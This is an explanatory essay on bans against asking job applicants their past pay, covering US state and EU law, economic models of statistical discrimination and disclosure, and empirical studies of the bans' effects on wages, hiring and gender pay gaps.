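# Pay-history bans, statistical discrimination by proxy, and limits on what AI systems may use to judge people

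## What pay-history bans forbid and what they are meant to stop

Pay-history bans forbid employers from asking job applicants what they earned before, and in some places from using the figure if they learn it anyway. Most of these laws come from US states and cities and are less than ten years old. A 2023 EU directive required every member state to have one by June 2026. Lawmakers pass these bans to stop low pay in one job from leading to low pay in the next, especially for women. Critics argue that employers who cannot see an applicant's past pay will guess it, perhaps from the applicant's sex or race.

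Suppose an analyst earns $54,000 for work that usually pays $60,000. She moves to a firm that offers new hires their past pay plus 10 percent, so she gets $59,400. A man with the same skills, who earned the full $60,000 at his old firm, gets $66,000. The gap between them has grown from $6,000 to $6,600, and after two more moves it reaches $7,986, even though every employer after the first applied the same rule to both of them.

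If her old pay was a fraction d below the usual rate w, an offer of past pay plus a markup m comes to (1 + m)(1 − d)w. The markup raises her pay and his by the same proportion, so d does not change. If the new firm had instead averaged her past pay with a $60,000 budget for the post, it would have offered $57,000, and the proportional shortfall would have halved. The more weight an employer puts on past pay, the longer an old underpayment lasts, and lawmakers who ban the question aim to reduce that weight to zero.

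### Asking, checking and relying

California Labor Code *§ 432.3* prohibits public and private employers from seeking an applicant's pay history, including benefits, "orally or in writing, personally or through an agent". The ban has no exception for the period after an offer.

Other states lift the ban once the employer makes an offer. Maine, Oregon and Delaware all let the employer ask about past pay, or at least confirm it, at that point, according to a tracker kept by HR Dive, a trade news site for personnel managers. How much this weakens the protection depends on whether the offer names a salary. If it does, the employer has already committed to a figure without knowing the old one. If the salary is still open, the employer can't reject the analyst over her past pay but can use it when negotiating the amount. Maryland and New Jersey prevent this by requiring the offer to include compensation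 before the employer may confirm past pay. Alabama's law is one of the weaker ones because it lets employers ask about past pay, though they may not reject an applicant for declining to answer.

A ban on asking applicants about their pay would achieve little if employers could ask their old bosses instead. Illinois therefore also bars inquiries to current and former employers, with exceptions for salaries on the public record and for internal applicants, according to SHRM, the American professional body for personnel managers. Michigan's rule for its own state departments goes further and stops them from searching public databases. California, by contrast, exempts salaries that are open to the public under records laws, which matters for anyone who has worked for a government.

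The bans differ most on pay that applicants mention without being asked. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *820 ILCS 112/10*, an employer who hears such a figure avoids a violation only by ignoring it, both in choosing whom to hire and in setting present or future pay. California is less strict, though it is often assumed to have the same rule. Its employers may not use past pay to decide whether to make an offer, but they may use a volunteered figure to set the salary. The digest of the California Legislature's *CA AB168*, the 2017 act that created the rule, shows that this was allowed from the start. HR Dive's entry for California gets the rule backwards, which suggests that some employers and applicants do too. California also bars employers from using past pay to justify a disparity in compensation, so an employer facing an equal-pay claim cannot defend paying a man more by pointing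 to his higher previous salary.

The Code of Virginia's *Seeking wage or salary history of prospective employees prohibited* lets an employer use and check a pay figure that an applicant volunteers, but only to support a salary above the initial offer, and only if the higher salary does not breach equal-pay law. Minnesota and Rhode Island have similar rules. Under these rules, the analyst's $54,000 can't be used to lower her offer. But the man can still cite a high salary to raise his, and then only equal-pay law limits the gap between them. The rules also give well-paid applicants a reason to disclose their pay. Employers may come to treat silence as a sign of low pay, which would push other applicants to disclose too, a process economists call unravelling.

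Even the strict bans in California, Illinois and Nevada let employers ask what an applicant expects to earn, and many people probably start from their present salary when they answer. Several of the laws also require employers to disclose pay. California requires a pay scale in every job posting by a firm with 15 or more employees, and Virginia requires a range in every public or internal posting. A posted range gives the analyst something other than her old salary to bargain from. Combining the two rules also complicates research, since a rise in women's pay after such a law could come from either the ban or the disclosure requirement.

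Penalties are modest. California's Labor Commissioner may fine an employer between $100 and $10,000 per violation. In Virginia, the attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Applicants there have a year to sue for their actual losses, but they have little basis for a suit if they never learn why their offers were low.

### How far the bans have spread

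Counts of American pay-history bans differ because they include different kinds of rules. GovDocs, a company that helps employers comply with labour law, lists 19 states and the District of Columbia as having bans that cover private employers. In July 2026, HR Dive's tracker listed 22 states because it also included Michigan, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, whose rules bind only state agencies. It also listed Puerto Rico and about two dozen cities and counties. Both lists include Alabama, whose law does not restrict what a private employer may ask, which leaves 18 states that do.

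Local bans fill some of the gaps. Kansas City, Philadelphia and four Ohio cities regulate private employers in states that do not, while Atlanta's policy covers only the city's own hiring. Philadelphia began enforcing its ordinance in September 2020, after a federal appeals court lifted an injunction against it. Michigan and Wisconsin forbid their local governments to pass such bans. Applicants for similar jobs a few miles apart can therefore have different rights. These differences are awkward for employers, but they let economists compare places that changed their law with those that did not.

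Virginia is the newest state with a pay-history ban. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the law in April 2026, after her predecessor had twice vetoed similar bills, and it took effect on July 1. It will be some time before anyone can measure its effects.

In Europe the obligation comes from the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Pay Transparency Directive. According to its recitals, the opening passages that give the reasons for a law, the aim is to "disrupt the perpetuation of the gender pay gap affecting individual workers over time". To that end, employers should not be allowed to ask about an applicant's current or past pay or "proactively try to obtain" it. That wording covers asking and searching but leaves open what an employer may do with a figure the applicant volunteers, the point on which American states differ most.

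A directive binds private employers only once a member state has written it into national law, and most have not. According to Trusaic's *EU Pay Transparency Directive* (2026), a monitor run by a pay-equity software company, only Slovakia, Italy, Lithuania and Malta met the deadline of 7 June 2026. Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* (2026) showed that by 20 November, laws were also in force in Greece and Spain. Estonia and Poland had adopted only the recruitment rules, which include the pay-history ban. Private-sector applicants therefore had the directive's protection in eight of the 27 member states. Finland's parliament had passed its laws, but the president had not yet approved them. Parts of Austria and Belgium had rules for public-sector jobs only.

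Some governments also object to the directive itself. Sweden has had a complete draft since February, but its government does not intend to introduce it and wants the directive reopened. An Estonian minister said that the country would rather pay a fine than burden its businesses with the remaining duties. Estonia did adopt a ban, but no state inspectorate enforces it. The European Commission restated in July that it would enforce the directive, though Davies (2026), in *Gender Pay Transparency Directive*, questioned what this meant in practice when only five states had passed final legislation. Euractiv reported in *Règles de transparence salariale* (2026) that two months later the Commission had opened no formal proceedings.

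### Signals, proxies and protected attributes

Employers want to know past pay because it is a signal, something they can observe that helps them estimate something they can't. SHRM's *More Jurisdictions Are Banning Salary-History Inquiries* (2019) reports two typical conclusions recruiters drew from it: one applicant is "too expensive", and another has earned so little that she "must be unqualified". "Too expensive" is a guess about the applicant's outside option, the best alternative she has, which sets the lowest offer she will accept. "Unqualified" is a guess about her productivity. For the underpaid analyst, the guess about productivity is wrong, but the guess about her outside option is right, because a firm can hire her for less than the man. Correcting employers' mistakes would therefore not by itself end the carry-over.

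The law forbids discrimination based on protected attributes, such as sex or race. Past pay is not a protected attribute, but it may reflect discrimination by an earlier employer, as well as skill, effort, hard bargaining, the local cost of living, and luck. Application forms don't separate these influences, so a ban removes useful information along with information that reflects past discrimination.

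A proxy is a permitted piece of information that correlates with a forbidden one and can stand in for it. Once the law forbids asking about past pay, an applicant's last employer, job title or salary expectation can each serve as a proxy for it. A three-year break on a CV can be a proxy for both past pay and sex, because it may point to lower past pay and women take such breaks more often.

Statistical discrimination means judging a person partly by the average of their group because individual information is incomplete. An employer does this if they don't know the analyst's pay, believe that women in her line of work earn less than men, and lower her offer to match, even if they feel no hostility towards women. Sex-discrimination law forbids this, but an employer can lower an offer without stating the reason, or without being fully aware of it.

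Hiding past pay therefore differs from hiding sex or race, and evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other. If a firm hides an applicant's sex from the manager who sets pay but leaves her pay history in the file, the manager still has detailed information about her, and any past underpayment carries over into the new salary. Under a pay-history ban, the manager loses a fact about the applicant but usually still learns her sex at the interview. Of the two policies, only the pay-history ban reduces what the manager knows about the individual while leaving her group visible, and employers gain from statistical discrimination when individual information is scarce.

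The two kinds of rule also help different people. A pay-history ban can help an underpaid man as much as an underpaid woman, and it can deprive a well-paid woman of the best evidence of her worth. A legislature that adopts one to narrow the pay gap between women and men is betting that the women held back by their past pay outnumber or outweigh the women helped by it.

### Three questions that people often run together

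"Employers get round the ban" combines at least three claims, though people arguing about these laws tend to treat it as a single claim. Answering one of them does not settle the others.

Under a ban, a firm might still infer the analyst's past salary of $54,000 from her last employer and job title, then add its usual 10 percent. If the inference is accurate, she gets the same low offer as she would have without the ban, even though the firm never considers her sex. Researchers can look for this by checking how closely offers still follow past salaries that employers never saw.

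The test of whether employers rely more on group membership under a ban is whether a woman and a man with otherwise identical files receive more unequal offers than before. An employer could make such offers without knowing what either of them used to earn.

Whether disadvantaged workers end up better or worse off depends on the combined size of all the effects. Suppose that after a ban the firm offers $64,000 to men with the analyst's qualifications and $62,000 to women. The firm now discriminates by sex, which its old formula did not do, but the analyst gets $2,600 more than the $59,400 she would have received under that formula. The answer can also depend on who counts as disadvantaged, since a woman whose last job paid $60,000 would have received $66,000 under the old formula and so loses $4,000. Wages can also rise among disadvantaged workers who get jobs while fewer of them get jobs,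 so a study of pay alone may miss part of the harm.

The same questions arise when a rule removes an input from an AI model that scores or ranks people or sets prices for them. The model may infer the missing information from the remaining data, or give more weight to data that correlate with sex or race, and the people the rule was meant to help may gain or lose as a result. The answers matter when a firm or regulator decides whether to allow the system to be used on real people.

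## What theory predicts when employers lose a signal

An employer who may no longer ask about past pay still has to decide whom to interview and how much to offer. Economists have built several models of these decisions, which give different predictions about whom a pay-history ban helps. Much of the difference comes from what the models assume employers learn from past pay, which could be how productive an applicant is or how little she would accept. The models also differ on whether employers' beliefs about women and men are correct, and on whether applicants disclose their past pay without being asked.

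### Guessing productivity from several clues

Phelps (1972), in *The statistical theory of racism and sexism*, proposed one of the two models from which later work on statistical discrimination descends. The article is only three pages long, and Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, spelled out its steps. A firm cannot see an applicant's true productivity. It knows that productivity in her group varies around some average, and it has a signal, such as a test score, that equals her true productivity plus a random error. If productivity and the error each follow a bell curve, the firm's best estimate is

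(1 − γ) × group average + γ × signal

where γ is the variance of productivity within the group divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the error. Variance measures how widely a quantity spreads around its average. With an error-free signal, γ is 1 and the firm can ignore the group. With a signal that is almost all error, γ is close to 0 and the firm gives everyone in the group nearly the same estimate.

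The same logic applies to several signals, provided their errors are independent. The firm weights each signal in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. The group average counts as one more signal, with a precision of 1 divided by the variance of productivity within the group. The weights add up to 1, so when a law removes one signal, the weights on all the others rise. Few managers do this arithmetic, but those who rely most on the signals that have predicted best in the past will come close to these weights.

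*Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action* (Fang and Moro, 2010) gives two reasons why a firm might estimate different productivity for a woman and a man with the same signal. The firm may believe that women are less productive on average, which lowers its estimate of every woman. Or it may find the signal less reliable for women, in which case it rates women with high scores below men with the same scores, and women with low scores above them, and the average estimate is the same for women and men. Phelps assumed a real difference in average ability between Black and white workers. Aigner and Cain found this disconcerting, because a theory of discrimination is supposed to explain unequal pay for equal ability.

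### A ban can help a woman while the firm relies more on her sex

In a simple example, productivity is measured in thousands of dollars a year and has a variance of 100 among women who apply for a post, so about two-thirds of them are within $10,000 of the average. The firm's interview of each applicant has an error variance of 100. Past pay is a better guide, with an error variance of 50. The precisions are 0.01 for the group average, 0.01 for the interview and 0.02 for past pay, so the firm's estimate of an applicant's productivity gives them weights of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. If a ban removes past pay, the group average and the interview each get a weight of 0.5.

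Suppose a woman's true productivity is 50, the true average for women, but the firm wrongly believes that average is 46. The firm's error, d, is 4 (d is an amount here, not a fraction as in the earlier pay formula). Her past pay understates her productivity by b, and the firm takes the figure at face value. Her interview gives an accurate impression. The firm then underestimates her productivity by 0.25d + 0.5b if it knows her past pay, and by 0.5d if it does not.

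| Past pay understates her by (b) | Shortfall when the firm knows past pay | Shortfall under a ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 |

If an earlier employer underpaid her by $6,000, as in the analyst's case, the ban halves the shortfall from $4,000 to $2,000. If her past pay was fair, the ban doubles the shortfall from $1,000 to $2,000. Past pay is one item in an average, so it lowers the estimate only if it is further below the truth than the other clues taken together. Those other clues leave a shortfall of $2,000 under the ban, so the ban makes no difference when she was underpaid by $2,000 (b = 2). How noisy past pay is affects how much she gains or loses, but not whether she gains or loses.

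In every row of the table, the ban doubles the weight the firm puts on its mistaken belief about women. When b is 6, the woman is still $2,000 better off, so the ban can raise her offer even though it makes the firm rely more on her sex.

The firm can gather other information to make up for the lost signal. If it adds a second interview, independent of the first and equally noisy, the group average and each of the two interviews get a third of the weight, and the shortfall drops from $2,000 to about $1,300. *'No More Credit Score'* (Shoag 2016) found that when American states banned credit checks on applicants, employers responded similarly by asking for more education and experience.

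A firm might also try to estimate the missing figure, which websites such as Glassdoor make easier by publishing typical salaries (Agan, Cowgill and Gee 2024, *The Gender Disclosure Gap*). The estimate would include whatever part of b the applicant shares with people whose files look like hers, for instance because her last firm paid everyone badly. It can't include the part that arose because the firm paid her less than colleagues with the same job title, since nothing else in her file records it.

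### When employers' beliefs are correct

Both d and b are mistakes by the firm, and economists disagree about how long such mistakes can last. Aigner and Cain note that a constant bias in a signal does no harm if employers know about it. A firm that knows women's past pay is $6,000 too low on average can add $6,000 back, but this correction won't be accurate for each woman. If half of the women lost $12,000 a year to underpayment and the other half lost nothing, adding $6,000 for every woman still underrates the first half and overrates the second. A ban could still help the women whom earlier employers underpaid most, at the expense of other women.

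Aigner and Cain doubt that d would survive competition. A firm that underrates women overpays for men by comparison and should lose business to rivals who judge better, unless all employers make the same error. This argument seems weaker for pay-setting than for hiring. A firm that underrates a woman and hires her at low pay profits from her work, so its accounts don't show the mistake. If it turns her away, it never learns how well she would have worked. The mistake is corrected only if a rival notices her and offers more.

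Agan and colleagues model a pay gap that comes from a difference in how much employers value women and men. They prove that a pay-history ban does not change this gap if employers know the true distributions of productivity, past pay and the other relevant traits in each group. The Phelps model shows why, since a firm with correct beliefs overrates some women and underrates others but gets the average right with or without past pay.

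Individual outcomes can change a lot even when the average doesn't. Suppose that women in some job have an average productivity of 46 and men 50, and that all the signals are unbiased. A woman and a man each have a productivity of 50. Using past pay, the firm estimates hers at 49 and his at 50. Under a ban, it estimates hers at 48 and his still at 50, so the gap between its estimates of two equally productive workers doubles. Women with a productivity below 46 gain, because the firm's estimates of them move up towards the average. Aigner and Cain would not call any of this economic discrimination, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity, but the law still counts it as sex discrimination.

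When employers' beliefs are wrong, the ban can widen or narrow the gap depending on the kind of mistake. Agan and colleagues discuss two that correspond closely to b and d. Some employers may not realise that women's and men's past pay come from different distributions, so they treat a woman's $54,000 and a man's $54,000 as equally good evidence, and removing that evidence helps women. Other employers may notice a small real difference between the groups and exaggerate it. In that case, a ban hurts women because their past pay was protecting them from a stereotype.

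### Precision and who loses most

Banning information can also hurt a group even when employers have no mistaken beliefs about it. In *Deleting a Signal*, Bartik and Nelson (2025) show that removing a signal harms the groups with a relative advantage in it, typically those for whom it is most precise compared with the alternatives. They developed this result to study bans on credit checks. They estimate that the noise in interviews and other screening tools has a standard deviation about 60 percent higher for Black job-seekers than for white ones. Aigner and Cain had already cited a similar case in education, where scores on the SAT, an American college entrance test, predicted Black students' grades less reliably than white students'.

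The earlier numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose two groups have the same average productivity of 50, the same variance and equally reliable pay records, but the standard deviation of interview errors is 60 percent higher in one of them. A firm hires only people whose estimated productivity is at least 60. When it knows past pay, about 12 percent of each group qualify. Under a ban, 8 percent of the group with more reliable interviews qualify, but only 3 percent of the other group do. Without past pay, the firm can't tell the best people in that group from the rest, so it rates nearly everyone in the group as close to average.

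The result does not depend on which group's past pay is higher. If every pay record in one group were $6,000 too low and employers knew it, they would add $6,000 to each record and the percentages would stay the same. A group can therefore have lower recorded pay and still lose the most when employers stop using pay records. This weakens a common argument for bans, that a group would gain from hiding its past pay because that pay is low on average.

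Whether women lose more than men by this route depends on how reliable pay records and interviews are for each sex, which theory can't settle. If women's past pay reflects career breaks and unequal treatment as well as skill, it is a less reliable guide to skill than men's past pay, and women lose less when it disappears. If interviewers misjudge women more often than men, women lose more. The type of job also matters, because an employer that turns away only the weakest applicants will reject fewer people from a group whose skill it can't judge well, since few of them will look weak enough to reject.

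Competition for scarce jobs increases the disadvantage of a group whose members employers can judge less precisely. Fang and Moro describe a 1996 model by Cornell and Welch in which members of the dominant group can send employers more signals than others. Both groups are equally qualified, but the highest estimates come disproportionately from the group that employers can judge more precisely. As the number of candidates per job grows, the chance that members of that group fill every job approaches certainty.

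Employers may also dislike uncertainty itself. Aigner and Cain show that a risk-averse firm pays less, on average, to a group whose signals are noisier. In the two-group example, a ban raises the variance remaining around the firm's estimate from 25 to 50 for the group with reliable interviews, and from 29 to 72 for the other group. A risk-averse firm would therefore lower its offers to both groups, with a larger cut for the group with less reliable interviews.

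Less precise information also reduces the reward for acquiring skills. In Lundberg and Startz's 1983 model, workers invest in training in proportion to γ, because γ is the share of any improvement that reaches their pay. In the example with one interview, the combined weight on individual information falls from 0.75 to 0.5 under the ban, which would cut investment by a third. In Arrow's 1973 model, the other founding model of statistical discrimination, the groups start out identical, but employers' low opinion of one group can become accurate because it gives that group's members little reason to train.

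Patty and Penn (2022), in *Ban The Box?*, use this kind of reasoning to study bans on asking about criminal records. In their model, groups differ in how many of their members have the chance to acquire skills. A ban can benefit either workers or employers at the other's expense, benefit both, or harm both. When the employer has a very precise test of skill, a ban always hurts the employer, and it helps disadvantaged workers if the population as a whole tends to have good chances to train but hurts them otherwise. The ban in this model hides group membership itself, so the results apply more directly to hiding sex or race than to hiding past pay. The model also fixes the wage, so it can't predict pay gaps. Still, it shows that a study of current applicants may miss effects on people who have yet to decide whether to train.

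### Past pay as a clue to what a worker will accept

So far past pay has mattered only as evidence of productivity. Employers would mainly use it that way when many of them bid for each worker, because bidding pushes pay up to the worker's productivity, but many workers have few bidders. The theoretical part of *Perpetuating wage inequality* starts from the point that an applicant may be willing to accept a wage below her productivity, because looking for work takes time, some places have few employers, the local economy may be weak, and other firms may discriminate. An employer who knows her current pay has a good idea of the lowest wage she would accept.

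Suppose the analyst, who earns $54,000, and the man, who earns $60,000, are each worth $66,000 to a new firm. Each will accept any offer that at least matches their current pay. If the firm knows both salaries, it offers her $54,000 and him $60,000. The firm judges both workers' ability correctly, and sex isn't part of its policy.

Under a ban, the firm must make the same offer to applicants who look alike. An offer of $60,000 attracts everyone and leaves a profit of $6,000 per applicant. An offer of $54,000 leaves a profit of $12,000, but only the low-paid accept it. If 40 percent of applicants are low-paid, the lower offer earns an average of $4,800 per applicant, so the firm offers $60,000 and the analyst gains $6,000. If 60 percent are low-paid, the lower offer earns $7,200, so the firm offers $54,000, the analyst gains nothing, and the man stays in his old job.

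The outcome is worse if the firm makes a separate guess for each sex. Suppose 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men are low-paid, so the firm offers women $54,000 and men $60,000. Before the ban, women earned $1,200 less than men on average. Afterwards, counting people who stay in their current jobs, they earn $3,600 less. No one's pay has fallen, but only low-paid men have gained. *The effects of salary history bans on wages, hiring, and wage gaps*, a theoretical article in *Economic Inquiry*, similarly concludes that relatively low earners benefit when firms cannot tailor offers to past pay, yet the gap between groups may widen. It also predicts that people change jobs less often, that young workers bargain less hard over their first salaries, and that firms hire more of them.

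*Salary History and Employer Demand* (Agan, Cowgill and Gee, 2023) combines the two interpretations of past pay in one model. Higher past pay raises the firm's estimates of both an applicant's value and what a rival would pay. Both lead the firm to offer a higher salary. A higher estimate of value makes a callback, an invitation to move forward in hiring, more likely, while a higher estimate of rival pay makes one less likely because the applicant may be too expensive to pursue. The overall effect on callbacks depends on whether estimated value increases more than the expected salary as past pay rises. In the paper's experiment, recruiters treated past pay as a stronger signal of competing offers than of quality.

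A ban that lasts through the hiring process should therefore bring more callbacks for well-paid applicants whom employers used to screen out as too expensive, and fewer for applicants who used to look like bargains. Even a ban that ends once the employer makes an offer can have this effect.

If firms mainly use past pay to learn what workers will accept, a ban shifts bargaining power to workers and leaves employers with no mistake to correct. Wages could then rise even though hiring became less efficient. Sran, Vetter and Walsh (2020) interpret their estimates this way in *Salary History Bans, Job Mobility, and Pay Gaps*. They found that hiring and job switching fell while wages rose for both sexes, and they describe the higher wages as "consistent with stronger worker bargaining".

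### Why applicants disclose when nobody asks

According to Sinha (2022), in *US Salary History Bans*, *Salary History Bans and Gender Discrimination* (Meli and Spindler, 2020) makes the simplifying assumption that employers know everyone's past pay before a ban and no one's afterwards. Under that assumption, well-paid workers can no longer show what they earned, which may make them less likely to change jobs. The assumption fits Illinois, which has a strict rule on pay figures that applicants volunteer, better than it fits Virginia.

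Where employers may use volunteered figures, a ban can fail even if everyone obeys it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the basic argument in 1981. Suppose four applicants earned $50,000, $60,000, $70,000 and $80,000, and past pay matches what each is worth. Employers compete, so they pay what they believe an applicant is worth. If all four stay silent, each gets the average, $65,000. The two best-paid applicants do better by disclosing. The average for the remaining two is then $55,000, so the one who earned $60,000 discloses too. The lowest-paid applicant gains nothing by disclosing, but employers can infer that whoever stays silent earned $50,000, so all four are paid what they would have been without the ban.

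Unravelling goes this far only if applicants don't mind disclosing, employers can check the figures, and everyone understands what the incentives lead people to do. Pay slips let employers check, but many people are uncomfortable talking about pay. Suppose each applicant would give up $6,000 to avoid that discomfort. The two best-paid still disclose. The applicant who earned $60,000 would gain only $5,000 by disclosing and so stays silent, and the two silent applicants get $55,000 each. The ban raises the lowest-paid applicant's pay by $5,000 and lowers the $60,000 applicant's pay by the same amount.

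In the 2024 model by Agan and colleagues, people differ in how much they mind disclosing their pay, so silent applicants include both people with low pay and people who dislike discussing it. Employers still rate silent applicants lower, but not at the bottom of the range. A group that minds disclosing more on average will disclose less, and the researchers' survey suggests that women mind more than men. An employer who knows this will infer less from a woman's silence than from a man's, while an employer who doesn't will underrate well-paid women who stay silent.

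Agan and colleagues treat the ban as making it harder for everyone to disclose their pay, since answering a question takes less initiative than raising the subject. When employers may ask, they can't distinguish applicants who disclose only if asked from those who always disclose. The ban instead groups these applicants with those who never disclose. Volunteering a salary also becomes a signal in its own right, which it could not be while everyone had to answer the question.

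In the 2023 model, low earners rather than high earners disclose their pay if employers find the best bargains among the low-paid and applicants care more about getting an offer than about its size. Employers then take silence as a sign that an applicant is expensive. The same ban could therefore make silence look bad in one occupation and good in another.

Sinha's model and the one in Tunc's *The Effect of Salary History Bans on Labor Market Reattachment* (2025) both let applicants choose whether to disclose their pay, but they reach opposite conclusions about women. Sinha's employer knows how productive an applicant is but not whether her current wage is high or low. Applicants find it uncomfortable to disclose their pay and also to refuse, and refusing is especially uncomfortable for women. The employer can make an offer that suits everyone or one that only low earners would accept without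 disclosing. If the employer asks about pay, the offer that suits everyone must be higher, because it must also compensate low earners for the discomfort of refusing. A ban removes that discomfort, so the employer may switch to the more generous offer. If it does, low-paid women gain and the pay gap narrows.

Sinha proves that a ban can narrow the gap this way under some starting distributions of wages, and argues that the skew this requires in women's wages fits actual earnings data. The proof doesn't show that bans usually have this effect, especially since Sinha designed the model to explain patterns already found in the data.

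Tunc's model includes the time it takes to find a job, which Meli and Spindler's leaves out. Unemployed workers and firms with vacancies meet at random, and each worker decides whether to reveal past pay. A ban raises the cost of revealing it. Firms respond by posting fewer vacancies per unemployed worker, so people search longer. Workers who reveal their pay earn more than before, while those who stay silent earn less. Tunc expects women to lose because men disclose more often, but the data used to test the model did not record who disclosed.

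Part of the difference comes from what applicants hide by not disclosing their pay. In Sinha's model, the employer already knows an applicant's productivity, so a low earner who stays silent hides only her weak bargaining position, and hiding it helps her. In Tunc's model, a job's output can differ between workers who reveal their pay and those who do not, which gives firms another reason to pay silent workers less.

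Unravelling may also take years, because workers have to discover that others are volunteering their pay, perhaps over several job searches, and employers have to learn how to interpret silence. Agan and colleagues warn that studies covering only a short time after a ban may miss this, so a ban that works at first may work less well after several years.

Several of these mechanisms can operate in the same labour market at once. The table shows the change expected from each after a ban. Proxies here include substitutes for past pay and traits that stand in for sex or race.

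| Mechanism | Pay | Callbacks | Search time | Weight on proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms lose a clue to productivity; group beliefs are correct | Average gap unchanged; strong workers lose and weak ones gain | Fewer for strong applicants, more for weak ones | Not modelled | Rises |
| Firms lose a clue to productivity; group beliefs are mistaken | Women gain if past pay understated them by more than the remaining clues do, and otherwise lose | Move in the same direction as pay | Not modelled | Rises, even where women gain |
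| Other signals are noisier for one group | That group's strongest workers lose most | Fewer for that group in selective jobs | Probably longer for that group in selective jobs | Rises most for that group |
| Firms lose a clue to the outside option | Low earners gain if firms raise offers to suit everyone; the gap between groups may still widen | More for the well-paid, fewer for the low-paid | Longer for well-paid people who get offers too low to accept | Rises for anything that predicts the outside option, including sex |
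| Full unravelling | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| Partial unravelling | Silent workers lose in Tunc's model; low-paid women gain in Sinha's | Depends on whether silence suggests low quality, a low price or a high one | Longer in Tunc's model | Rises for silent applicants |

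## Wages, hiring and pay gaps after the bans

Economists have tested these predictions mainly with wage surveys, using a method called difference-in-differences. They compare the change in pay in places that adopted a ban with the change over the same years in places that did not, and attribute the difference to the ban. This is valid only if pay would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the ban.

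Estimates of the bans' effect on women's pay range from a rise of about 6 percent to a fall of more than 14 percent. Each estimate has a standard error, which measures how far chance alone could have moved it. If the method is sound, the true effect usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

Most of the studies use the Current Population Survey (CPS), in which the US government interviews about 60,000 households a month. Each household is interviewed for four months, left alone for eight, then interviewed for four more. Interviewers ask about earnings at the end of each four-month spell, so researchers see the same person's pay twice, a year apart. They also ask whether people have a new employer, which lets researchers identify many recent job changers.

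### Gains for women, job changers and people who started work in a recession

Hansen and McNichols (2020), in *Information and the Persistence of the Gender Wage Gap*, studied the first statewide bans, mainly California's, and found that the ratio of women's earnings to men's rose by 1 percent. They checked this against a synthetic control, a weighted mix of states without bans that had followed the same path as the ban state before the law. Most of the rise came from people who had recently switched jobs. A ban should mainly affect them, since a firm already knows what its own staff earn. The rise was also concentrated among workers over 35 and in households whose children were all older than five. Many women in those groups may have had low past pay because of years spent on childcare, though the wage data don't show whether this is why they gained.

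Sinha found a larger effect in CPS data for 2010 to 2019, comparing ten states whose bans covered all employers with states that had no statewide ban. Among hourly workers, the pay gap between women and men narrowed by 2.0 percentage points (standard error 0.8), from about 11.5 percent after adjustment for education, occupation and similar characteristics. The gap in weekly earnings, which include salaried workers, narrowed by 1.9 points (0.8). The narrowing came mostly from a rise in women's pay, since men's pay hardly changed.

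The hourly estimate depends on what the model adjusts for. Without separate trends by industry or sex, it is between 0.7 and 1.0 points, and chance could easily explain it. Adding a trend for each industry raises the estimate to 1.4, and adding one for women raises it to 2.0. The trend for women is reasonable because their pay may already have been changing differently before the bans, but a straight line fitted to ten years of data can be wrong in the last two, when most of these bans took effect. The weekly estimate varies less, at 1.4 to 1.9 points in all but the crudest version of the model.

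CLEAR's *Essays on information asymmetries in labor markets* (2026), a US Department of Labor review of Sinha's work, rates the causal evidence as moderate. The reviewers note that the ban states already had smaller pay gaps, so those states may have been doing other things to reduce them. Sinha answers that the gaps in states with and without bans moved in parallel until the bans began.

To deal with this problem, James Bessen, Erich Denk and Chen Meng made two comparisons in *Perpetuating wage inequality* (2024). They compared private-sector workers in counties with a ban to workers in nearby counties in the same local labour market but across a state border. They also compared people who had changed employer in the past three months with people who had stayed. Public concern about unequal pay might raise the pay of all women in a state, but a ban should mostly affect new hires, so subtracting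 the stayers' raises from the job changers' raises removes much of what the ban did not cause.

After this subtraction, job changers gained 4.0 percent (0.5), women who changed jobs gained 6.2 percent (1.3), and non-white job changers gained 5.8 percent (1.5). HR Dive reported the figure for newly hired women before the subtraction, which was 7.8 percent.

Bessen and colleagues calculate that a ban removes 43 percent of the 14.3 percent pay gap between women and men who change jobs. That looks too high, because they divide women's whole gain by the gap even though men who changed jobs also gained about 2 percent relative to men who stayed. If we subtract men's gain, the gap narrows by about 4 points, or 29 percent.

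Mask (2021, *Salary History Bans and Healing Scars from Past Recessions*) studied people who started work when jobs were scarce. Their first employers could hire them at low pay, and their pay tends to stay lower for years. This shortfall reflects when they started work more than their ability. In the earlier example's terms, their past pay understates their productivity by a large b, so they should be among those a ban helps most.

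CPS data for 2013 to May 2021 support this. Mask compared people who had started working when their state's unemployment rate was 5 percentage points higher than usual with people who had started in normal times. Bans raised the first group's hourly wages by 3.4 percent and weekly earnings by 5.45 percent relative to the second. Among those with one to five years' experience, this removed about 90 percent of the original pay penalty for starting when unemployment was high. The gains were larger for women than for men, and much larger for non-white workers than for white workers. Workers who had started in better times saw no clear change in pay, but they changed jobs less often, as theory predicts for well-paid people who can no longer show what they earned.

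### Lower pay, longer searches and fewer moves

Jesse Davis, Paige Ouimet and Xinxin Wang used freedom-of-information requests to collect 15 million pay records of public employees in 36 states, 14 of which had bans by December 2019. According to UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Could Policies Aiming to Close the Gender Pay Gap be Lowering Wages* (2021), they found that bans lowered new hires' pay by 3 percent and had no significant effect on the pay gap between newly hired women and men. The gap narrowed modestly in occupations with many men or a large initial gap, but only because men's pay fell by more than women's. Davis thinks risk-averse employers made more cautious offers once they could not see past pay.

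It is doubtful that private firms would do the same. Bessen and colleagues note that civil-service pay grades leave little to bargain over, and that 61 percent of public-sector job ads already stated the pay in 2019. Hiding past pay therefore does little to help public-sector applicants bargain. They also found that after bans, public employers hired fewer highly educated people and fewer people whose earlier pay was high for their qualifications. Average pay among new hires would then fall even if no applicant received a worse offer. Sinha instead found that the pay gap between women and men in public jobs widened by 2 to 3 points because men's pay rose, but those figures cover all public employees, not only new hires.

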